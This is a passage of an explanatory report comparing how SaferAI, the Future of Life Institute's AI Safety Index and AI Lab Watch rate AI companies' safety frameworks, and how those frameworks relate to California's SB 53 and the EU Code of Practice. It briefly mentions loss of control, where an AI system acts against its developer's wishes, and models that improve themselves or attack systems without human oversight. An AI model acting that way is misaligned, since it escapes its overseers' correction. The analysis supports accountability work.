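SaferAI weighted each criterion by how important it thought the criterion was for managing risk, and others could reasonably choose different weights. The next table shows results for the five highest-scoring companies under two alternative weightings. SaferAI did not publish these figures, which are calculated from the rounded dimension scores in its published table.

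| Developer | Equal weights | Risk treatment counted twice | Governance left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 35.6 | 29.3 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 34.2 | 32.7 |
| G42 | 24.3 | 24.2 | 19.7 |
| Meta | 21.3 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 20.5 | 21.8 | 23.3 |

If risk treatment counts double, Google DeepMind's score is (22 + 21 + 27 + 27 + 12) / 5 = 21.8, and it moves ahead of Meta. This weighting is natural for someone who cares more about a company's safeguards than its procedures. The resulting order also matches the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which expert reviewers graded Google DeepMind's framework C and Meta's C-.

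Leaving out governance changes the ranking more. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, falls from third place to fifth, below Meta and Google DeepMind, which tie. OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic by more than three points. Counting governance twice has the opposite effect and puts Google DeepMind below Microsoft.

Anthropic and OpenAI score at least six points higher than every other company in all of these versions, so the finding that they have the most developed frameworks by SaferAI's criteria is fairly robust. The order of the two and G42's rank both depend on how much weight governance is given.

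### What almost every framework lacks

The low scores cluster in five areas, and some of them are easier to excuse than others.

Companies' frameworks cover risks they have already identified, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. SaferAI also looked for a commitment to search for risks nobody had listed, for instance through open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without being told what to look for. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on this criterion, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Amazon received 10% for saying that red teamers help with "surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". OpenAI's first framework did include a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk, but OpenAI removed it from the second.

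Meta is the partial exception, as it says it may add new risk domains after a model is in use and design tests for them. However, this process starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so Meta could miss lesser but still harmful abilities.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance. None got any credit for a tolerance that quantifies both probability and severity. Meta scored highest, at 22%, nearly all of it for a tolerance stated in words. Companies usually promise to keep risk "acceptable" or to prevent "severe" harm without defining either term, so an outsider can't tell whether a given decision kept the promise.

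Mitigations are weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. SaferAI looked for assurance processes, which are ways of producing positive evidence that a capable model won't cause harm. The median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" for safety but gave no road map. Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches, and OpenAI described how a safe model would behave but set no measurable threshold. Stelling and colleagues accept that this lack of detail may reflect honest uncertainty about an unsolved research problem, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how well prepared a company is for the risk that some researchers consider the worst.

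Immature science does not excuse the companies' low scores on independent oversight. Only Anthropic describes an executive risk officer in any detail, and only G42 has a formal risk committee at management level. Only OpenAI and Naver clearly make a board committee responsible for risk. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored 0% on letting outside evaluators write their reports without company interference, which matters because an outside test is much less useful if the company can rewrite the findings.

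External audit is the strongest part of this area, with G42 scoring 90% and Anthropic 75%. SaferAI quotes G42's commitment to annual external audits "to verify compliance with the Framework", a firmer promise than the review of adequacy in METR's excerpts. So on SaferAI's reading, G42 as well as Anthropic has promised an outside check on its own conduct.

The last weakness is wording that leaves decisions to the company's discretion. Most companies say they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and executives usually make the final decision. Several also assess their risk relative to competitors. Google DeepMind compares its models with what is already widely available, and Anthropic, in the version SaferAI scored, reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent protection had already reached the same capability. If one company relaxes its safeguards,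 the baseline for the others falls too. Stelling and colleagues also report the Frontier Model Forum's argument for this flexibility, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company whose competitors go ahead regardless.

They conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for a company's own learning than as commitments outsiders can hold it to. Vague wording and deferred plans are tolerable in a working document for a new field, but they are a serious fault in one that a regulator intends to rely on.

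### Two companies that lost points by revising

xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions of their frameworks while SaferAI was working, which let the researchers score the old and new texts against the same criteria. Both companies lost points.

In February 2025, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the August version of its safety framework, it says only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced a plan to notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers with a statement that it "may notify" them. SaferAI lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, external audit, escalation procedures and information sharing.

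METR's count for xAI rose between the same two versions because the new text covered more of METR's elements, but SaferAI deducted points because its verbs were weaker, which made xAI's commitments less firm. A reader who followed only one of the two evaluations would misunderstand what xAI had changed.

Google DeepMind's changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework were more numerous:

- It had defined one threshold for AI research as accelerating progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new text refers to "historical rates" without a figure.
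- It merged two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks into a single definition.
- It had promised to update its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) through red teaming and revised threat models. It now says it may update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary.
- It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".
- It now allows itself to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

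These losses barely affect the overall scores. For example, the criterion on defining risk thresholds in words makes up about 2% of the total, so a fall from 50% to 25% on it would lower a company's overall score by about half a point. Backsliding is therefore easier to see in SaferAI's scores on individual criteria.

Stelling and colleagues criticize both companies for not explaining the changes, but don't claim that either became less careful. A company might improve its internal practice while simplifying its public text, or drop a promise after learning that it was badly calibrated. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a change was made for reasons like these or because the company became less careful. They contrast this with Anthropic, which published a long explanation when it removed its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026. Explaining a change doesn't make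 the commitment stronger, but it lets critics dispute the company's reasons.

### Why METR's count is high and SaferAI's scores are low

In its December 2025 table, METR credits these twelve companies with 89 of 108 possible elements, or 82%. SaferAI's median score for the same companies is 18%. Some of the difference arises because METR checked whether a framework contains a given kind of provision, for which a single sentence can be enough, whereas SaferAI rated how completely the framework specifies that provision and usually gave a single sentence 10% or 25%.

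METR and SaferAI separately assessed full capability elicitation, the effort to find out the most a model can do. The five companies that METR did not mark as addressing it (Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA) are also the only ones that scored 0% on SaferAI's elicitation criterion. SaferAI's scores for the seven companies that METR did mark range from 25% for Amazon to 90% for OpenAI.

METR and SaferAI agree less on the timing of evaluations. METR gave credit to OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, accepting a description of when in a model's life the tests take place. SaferAI, which wanted a schedule tied both to the calendar and to growth in the computing power behind a model, scored all three at 0%.

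The choice of criteria widens the gap further because METR's nine elements come from the industry's own documents, whereas many of SaferAI's 65 criteria describe things no AI company had written down, such as a numerical risk tolerance or a guarantee that outside evaluators can report freely. SaferAI's 18% score measures companies against what SaferAI thinks a nuclear operator would expect.

### Objections to the scores

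One objection is that this benchmark is unfair to a young industry. Aviation and nuclear power developed their current practices over decades of learning from accidents, and nobody has an agreed method for calculating the probability that a chatbot will contribute to an epidemic. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural at this stage, but they argue that AI companies can't safely take that long, because some of the possible harms are irreversible and capabilities can grow faster than safeguards. They also point to the peer ceiling, which consists entirely of provisions that at least one AI company has already adopted in writing.

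The reply works well for governance and less well for risk analysis. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which Papadatos and Murray co-wrote with nine others and published on SaferAI's site in September 2026, draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out the unresolved questions in quantitative risk modeling. A company can hardly be blamed for lacking a fully worked-out numerical tolerance while the people who want one are still deciding how to calculate it. It could still state a rough one, as SaferAI has urged, and correct it later.

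The scores also depend on judgment. SaferAI's defense is that anyone who disagrees with a score can read the quotation and reasoning behind it, which is harder with grades from a panel of experts. Some of the judgments changed when the researchers revised the paper. An earlier version gave Meta 75% and OpenAI 25% for their policies on pausing development. The revised version gives both 50%, although neither company had changed its framework in the meantime. With the revision, OpenAI replaced Meta as the highest scorer in risk analysis.

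Individual scores can evidently move by a full step of the scale when the same team rereads the same text. The overall scores were much more stable. No company's total changed by more than one point between the two versions, and the order of the twelve stayed the same. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only one point, so its first place is within the margin of error.

A company's practice may be better than its framework, which is the objection companies are most likely to raise. Stelling and colleagues answer that the public needs published commitments when there is no strong regulation to guarantee that risks stay acceptable, and that companies have little reason to keep risk management plans secret when they aren't sensitive. They also note that some companies with small safety teams outscored companies with larger ones, and speculate that a safety team that can't get a promise into the framework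 may not have much influence over release decisions either. That seems plausible, but they offer no evidence for it, and a framework could also lack firm promises because the company's legal department dislikes them.

A company's practice may also fall short of its safety framework, as when xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised. The researchers acknowledge that rating frameworks could encourage "safetywashing", in which companies write impressive commitments and ignore them.

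They also list as a limitation that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. A framework can therefore score highly by fully describing a weak measure. For example, G42 scored 90% for its risk committee because its framework clearly names the members, all of whom are G42's own executives and managers. The score is little evidence of whether those people would stop a profitable release.

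### The ratings before and since

SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, ran from 0 to 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company was still far from strong risk management, which began above 4. These ratings were based on all of a company's public documents, including model cards and research papers, while the later method covers only the framework. SaferAI said it made the change because large companies publish more and would gain an advantage from sheer volume, and because a good safety measure in one model card doesn't commit the company to repeating it.

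SaferAI's first ratings had three dimensions and left out governance. SaferAI explained that governance influences everything else a company does about risk, so scoring it separately might count the same strengths twice. It intended to include governance next time despite the difficulty, and governance became a quarter of the score. Double counting is still a reasonable concern, and another reason not to read much into rankings that depend on the governance score.

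According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI released ratings in July 2025 that used 65 criteria and percentage scores. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse in that round than in 2024. Because SaferAI had changed its scale, its criteria and the documents it read, the drop can't show that either company had weakened its practices. The comparison of Google DeepMind's earlier and later texts is much better evidence.

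The revised paper appears to contain SaferAI's latest scores, but its score for Anthropic is already out of date because it is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic justified the February 2026 rewrite of the policy as a response to a collective action problem. The danger depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic argued that slowing down alone would only leave it behind.

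The new version would probably lose points on SaferAI's criterion for pausing development, where Anthropic had 50%. That criterion makes up 3.25% of the total (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25). If Anthropic's score on it fell to zero and nothing else changed, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points overall and drop behind OpenAI. But in April 2026 Anthropic also authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. That would presumably raise its scores on SaferAI's criteria for oversight and external audit.

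## Expert grades in the AI Safety Index, and why rankings differ

SaferAI reads one document per company and scores it with fixed weights. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index works differently. The institute's staff compile a file on each company, covering its safety framework, test reports, research, lawsuits and press coverage, and seven outside experts read the files and give letter grades. The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition, called Summer 2026, in July 2026. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

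- risk assessment, meaning the tests a company has run on its current models and any outside checks on those tests;
- current harms, including safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers;
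- information sharing, including the company's stance on regulation.

The institute picks companies mainly by their models' rank on Arena, a public leaderboard, and includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Only five of the index's nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) are also among the twelve in SaferAI's ranking. G42, which SaferAI ranks third, isn't in the index.

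### Evidence, survey and grading

The Summer 2026 index uses evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it is public, including investigative journalism about practices that companies have not disclosed. The institute uses benchmark results from Stanford University, the Center for AI Safety and others rather than testing models itself.

It also emails each company a survey, which had 35 questions this time. Almost half were about whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing before release, the company's internal use of its models, and its safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

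The survey adds information that isn't in the frameworks. For example, Google DeepMind's framework doesn't mention any internal channel for reporting concerns, but the company described its whistleblowing policy in its survey response. The latest survey also asks about a company's financial and governance ties to the outside evaluators it names. The institute says it can't verify the companies' answers and has to assume that official statements are true. Answering the survey is also one of the indicators for information sharing.

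Reviewers grade the domains that match their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain, and decide how much weight each indicator gets. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American college scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, an F is 0, and a plus or minus moves a grade by 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. The grading scales describe absolute standards, so every company could get an A, or every company could get an F.

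### The grades

| Developer | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
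| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letters. The institute appears to round down, since Anthropic received a C+ (2.3) for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had three of them graded it one step higher in that domain. The index is inconsistent about this grade, listing a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The text also states that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, while the table shows nothing above a D+.

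Some changes since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), are larger. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because its grade improved and partly because xAI and Z.ai, which had been ahead of it, both fell. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. The comparison is imperfect because the institute added two indicators on current harms, for serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer joined the panel. xAI got an F for current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to generate sexual images of minors. The published grades don't show how far xAI would have fallen without the new indicators.

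Existential safety was the weakest domain in both editions. In December, according to The Independent, no company scored above a D and five failed. In July, the best grade was a D+ and six companies failed.

### What the safety framework domain asks

This domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions, from risk identification to governance. SaferAI also supplied the evidence for it, but the panel did all the grading. The reviewers had newer versions of the frameworks than those SaferAI scored, including version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's, and a rewritten framework that Meta published in April 2026.

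On the institute's scale, a C is a basic framework that names risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds or detail on governance. A B covers the key areas, with minor gaps. Reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed. They credited Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to RAND's levels, but criticized it for not saying who has the authority to decide. Meta's new framework names the Chief AI Officer as the person who approves releases, and reviewers praised its analysis of how a model could lead to a catastrophe (threat modeling). However, it discloses no performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks. xAI's framework says the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies, and reviewers described its thresholds as "effectively non-binding".

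Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D-, although neither has published a framework and the scale reserves an F for companies without a credible one. Reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. So even in the domain closest to SaferAI's work, the panel considered more than the text of the frameworks.

The domain is also a poor fit for Chinese companies, which answer more to government rules and standards than to their own policies. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for this reason, but the domain still mostly rewards published frameworks. The institute acknowledges that it isn't obvious whether a company is more likely to follow its own voluntary promises or a draft government standard.

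### Weaker promises to pause

The index's most widely reported finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as their models neared dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind is the clearest example. Version 1.0 of its framework said "we would put on hold further deployment or development" if it couldn't meet its own requirements in time. Version 2.0 said its response plan "may involve" such a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not commit to a hold.

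In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Since version 3.0 of its safety framework, it has committed only to delay as needed, and only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead over competitors.

OpenAI's change is harder to interpret. Its first framework allowed it to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. Under the second, OpenAI promises to halt only at the Critical threshold, and it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It may do so only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the exception, though OpenAI would judge whether it had met them.

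One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel shares SaferAI's concern that when companies tie their safeguards to their competitors', one company's retreat lowers the standard for all. Anthropic maintains that if it stopped alone, it would only fall behind. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. The institute objects that these proposals don't define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

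The panel and the companies therefore disagree about whether a unilateral pause would do any good. Quotations from the frameworks can't settle that, but they show that the wording changed and in which direction. Axios reasonably inferred in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

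Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks don't support that claim, because they show only that companies reserve the right to do so, and a company may act more cautiously than its framework requires. For example, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development under the weaker framework, after the index had stopped collecting evidence.

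### An advocacy group as examiner

The Future of Life Institute says in its summary of the index that the aim is to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" as a counterweight to commercial incentives. In early 2026 the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules at federal and state level. An obvious objection is that low grades help its cause by making voluntary efforts look inadequate.

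The Future of Life Institute leaves all the grading to a panel of outside volunteers, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, Sharon Li, who studies the reliability of machine learning systems, and Robert Trager, who works on international governance at Oxford. The institute also publishes the grading sheets, so a company can check the facts it was graded on.

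Under this arrangement the institute does not set the grades, but it does choose the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence. Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. Because it keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot check whether a sympathetic or hostile reviewer skewed an average.

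Companies also score higher on some indicators for taking certain political positions. Under information sharing, reviewers consider whether a company supports AI safety laws and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The published scores allow a rough check on how much the information-sharing grade affects the ranking. Multiplying a company's overall score by six, subtracting its information-sharing grade and dividing by five gives its average over the other domains. For OpenAI that is (2.28 × 6 − 2.7) / 5, or about 2.2. The averages for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are about 2.5, 1.9 and 1.3, so the top four stay in the same order. A company that thinks the index is too pessimistic could still object to the level of the grades, since the same people applied the standard in every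 domain.

### Why Google DeepMind and Meta change places

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead, by 2.01 to 1.32. The index's domain grades show where the difference comes from.

| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta | Gap in grade points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | 1.0 |
| Current harms | C | D- | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | C | C- | 0.3 |
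| Existential safety | D | F | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ | 0.4 |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ | 1.4 |

The gap is smallest for safety frameworks, the only domain that covers roughly what SaferAI scored. On the text alone, the two companies score close together in both comparisons. Their order differs, but SaferAI's one-point margin is too small to be meaningful, and the panel read later versions of the frameworks.

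Google DeepMind's lead comes from what it does outside its framework. It has a longer record of safety research, supports outside researchers, and reports its tests in more detail. Reviewers marked Meta down for a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety and for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee may say about the company. Google DeepMind would still lead in the other five domains if a reader interested only in catastrophic risk disregarded the verdict.

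AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) ran alone, favored Google DeepMind for a similar reason. It listed actions companies could take to improve safety and collected public information on what each was doing. In mid-2025 Google DeepMind scored 13% for sharing information about risks and 26% for planning for the early arrival of dangerous capabilities, while Meta scored 0% on both. Meta's main strength was its careful policy, but writing a policy earns a company few points on a list of actions.

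SaferAI's rankings also shifted when it changed which documents it counted. In its October 2024 ratings, which included research papers and model cards as well as frameworks, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score, according to Semafor. When SaferAI switched to reading only frameworks, Meta moved ahead. Meta had also published its first framework between the two rounds, and SaferAI had changed its criteria, so the switch wasn't the only cause. But excluding research was bound to lower Google DeepMind's score more than Meta's.

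AI Lab Watch's categories also rank companies differently, so any overall ranking depends on how its author weights them. xAI scored 28% for sharing information about risks, more than double Google DeepMind's score, but 0% for planning. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site mostly as a collection of information. The site is also out of date, because Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025, before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published their current frameworks.

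### What a rank can support

SaferAI's ranking compares how fully companies have committed themselves in writing, so it is useful to someone who wants to hold a company to its word later, whatever its laboratories do now. The index reflects how a panel worried about AI risk judges each company's public record, which makes it more useful to an employee choosing where to work or a journalist asking which company takes safety more seriously. Neither ranking is much help in comparing companies a point or two apart.

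A company's rank doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A careless company with a weak model may pose less risk than a fairly careful one with the most capable model. Mistral ranks last, and the institute requires the index to include a European company whether or not one is at the frontier. Anthropic ranks first, and the grading sheets describe it as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, with the strongest model at the time.

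The rankings agree most closely that all the companies score poorly. SaferAI's top score is 34%, and Anthropic got no higher than a C+ in either of the last two editions of the AI Safety Index. On AI Lab Watch, no company scored above 5% for protecting model weights against the most capable state-backed hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. SaferAI and the index both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and all three rankings rate the companies as least prepared for the most advanced systems.

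The agreement among the AI Safety Index, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch is weaker evidence than it would be if the three had investigated separately. The index takes its framework indicators from SaferAI and part of its record of safety research from AI Lab Watch, and all three projects chose their standards with catastrophic risk in mind. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is unlikely could accept every fact in the grading sheets and still give higher grades.

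## Comparing frameworks with legal requirements

A company can dismiss a low score from SaferAI or a low grade from the Future of Life Institute by rejecting the standards those organizations chose, but it can't dismiss a law that way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now give safety frameworks legal weight.

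### What the rules require

SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), its main requirements have applied since January 1, 2026, and some provisions take effect later. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to a list of subjects, including capability thresholds. The law exempts smaller companies.

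The statute lists subjects but does not set how strict a company must be on any of them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog nonprofit the Midas Project: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company must then follow the rules it chooses, and each violation can cost it up to $1 million, depending on severity.

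The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Signing the Code is one way for providers to show that they meet those duties. Signatories must write a framework with specified contents and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code binds only its signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so a gap between its framework and the Code does not violate a commitment, but the Act still applies to Meta.

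New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while the most demanding bills failed. Because legislators took part of the standard from the companies it applies to, compliance with these laws is limited evidence of a framework's quality. OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, August 2026).

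### The legal passages in METR's catalogue

In the December 2025 edition of its catalogue, METR printed provisions from the Code and SB 53 below quotations from the companies, under the label "Relevant regulatory guidance". It did not say whether any company complied.

The layout makes some differences in coverage easy to see. Under automated AI research, METR quotes the Code's passage on loss of control, which mentions models that improve themselves or create other models, but quotes nothing from SB 53. The California law defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the law's listed categories, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and automated research isn't one of them.

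The Code covers models that make cyberattacks easier for malicious people, whereas the SB 53 passage that METR quotes concerns a cyberattack that the model itself carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Amazon's cyber threshold, a model that helps a moderately skilled person discover and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities, is much closer to the Code's definition.

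### Capability thresholds side by side

METR's comparison quotes two of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if, with tools and without human help, it can find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal.

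Section 22757.12(a)(2) of SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers. OpenAI describes both its thresholds and its process for testing models against them, so a reader can be fairly confident that it has addressed the subject, though the subsection doesn't require the thresholds to be good ones.

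Measure 4.1 of the Code is more demanding. For each systemic risk that a signatory identifies, it must define tiers that meet three conditions:

- they are defined in terms of what the model can do;
- they are measurable;
- at least one of them is a tier the model has not reached.

OpenAI's thresholds clearly meet the condition on capabilities, but whether they are measurable is debatable. OpenAI doesn't quantify "many" systems or "hardened" targets, and it writes that its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A regulator might accept that because the tests behind the judgment produce measurements, or might want a stated score, and the wording of Measure 4.1 doesn't settle the question.

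Whether a framework meets the condition about an unreached tier depends on the model as well as the text. OpenAI met it easily until Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's newer legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, has three cyber tiers, and its definition of Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Unless OpenAI has added a fourth tier, Astra has reached the highest one, and a text that met Measure 4.1 in May may have stopped meeting it by September without any edit.

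The absence of another tier from OpenAI's published document would not prove a breach. OpenAI calls the document a "publicly available summary" of the framework it maintains under the Code, and the full version may contain another tier. The comparison gives the AI Office reason to ask whether it does, which can be confirmed only from the unpublished framework. The same question will arise for any signatory with one threshold per risk, such as Amazon, which sets a single critical threshold for each.

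### Studies that match practice to the rules

*Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025) compared company documents with the Code's third draft before METR made its own comparison. Lily Stelling, who later led SaferAI's scoring paper, and other researchers searched the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each proposed measure. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

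The researchers wanted to show regulators which measures had precedents in the industry, and they warned that a match was not a sign of legal compliance. The study still makes it harder for companies to call the draft's requirements unprecedented.

Text has also been borrowed in the other direction, from the rules to company documents. METR (2025) wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code and to a lesser extent on METR's own catalogue. A company that adapts the example will match many of the Code's headings, so comparing headings will reveal little about the company. METR cautions that the example may not fully adhere to the Code.

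The AEI and CSIS studies from 2026 compare laws with one another, while *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares company documents with one legal duty, to account for changes. Under SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed.

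Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Eight of the revisions had such an account. For 30% of the material changes, the account didn't even mention the general type of commitment that had changed. For another 34%, it named the type but not what had happened to it. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the revision that removed a numerical benchmark from one of them.

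Claude models did most of the coding under Zhu's supervision, and no other person coded the changes independently. When Zhu had different models recode a sample, the main figures changed by only a few points. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction, because a company can currently meet its duty to justify a revision while leaving readers to find the changes themselves.

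### Two documents at one company

The law has also changed which document a comparison should use. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 on December 19, 2025, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as both its internal guidebook and a model for industry-wide standards. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, with the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its designated framework under California law and the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. xAI kept to one document. Two days before SB 53 took effect, it replaced its Risk Management Framework with one whose title echoes the statute's term.

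SaferAI scored Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy. That is reasonable for a study of how fully a company has set out its risk management, but the score does not show whether Anthropic complies with SB 53, because compliance depends on a different document.

Commitments can also move between a developer's safety policy and its compliance framework. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included plans for audits of its security program, with independent validation of its risk assessments and testing by renowned experts. Version 3.0 dropped these plans. The compliance framework states more loosely that Anthropic's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Zhu counts the commitment as relocated, and notes that Anthropic's account of the revision never connects the two documents. Someone who read only the policy would think the commitment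 had disappeared.

Outsiders also cannot check the history of the compliance framework. Its changelog describes four versions up to July 2026, but Anthropic's portal no longer offered the first three when Zhu collected the documents.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework set nearly identical thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but they differ in the safeguards they require. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that crosses the High threshold must have "robust and effective safeguards" before release. The tier tables in the Frontier Governance Framework contain descriptions and examples but no required safeguards, and OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations that it tailors "as appropriate". The Frontier Governance Framework is therefore looser, although it is the one OpenAI presents as legally binding in California. It is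 uncertain whether a court would agree that the Preparedness Framework falls outside the law.

### What counts as breaking one's own framework

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI observe that what constitutes a violation of SB 53 "remains legally unclear". No regulator has an obvious way to clarify it. An earlier version of the bill let the state's attorney general write rules, but the final version replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology to the Legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. That leaves the question mostly to courts and lawmakers.

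*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists how much detail to require in frameworks as one of the choices California faces as it implements the law. The more detail California requires, the easier it will be to show that a company has broken its framework.

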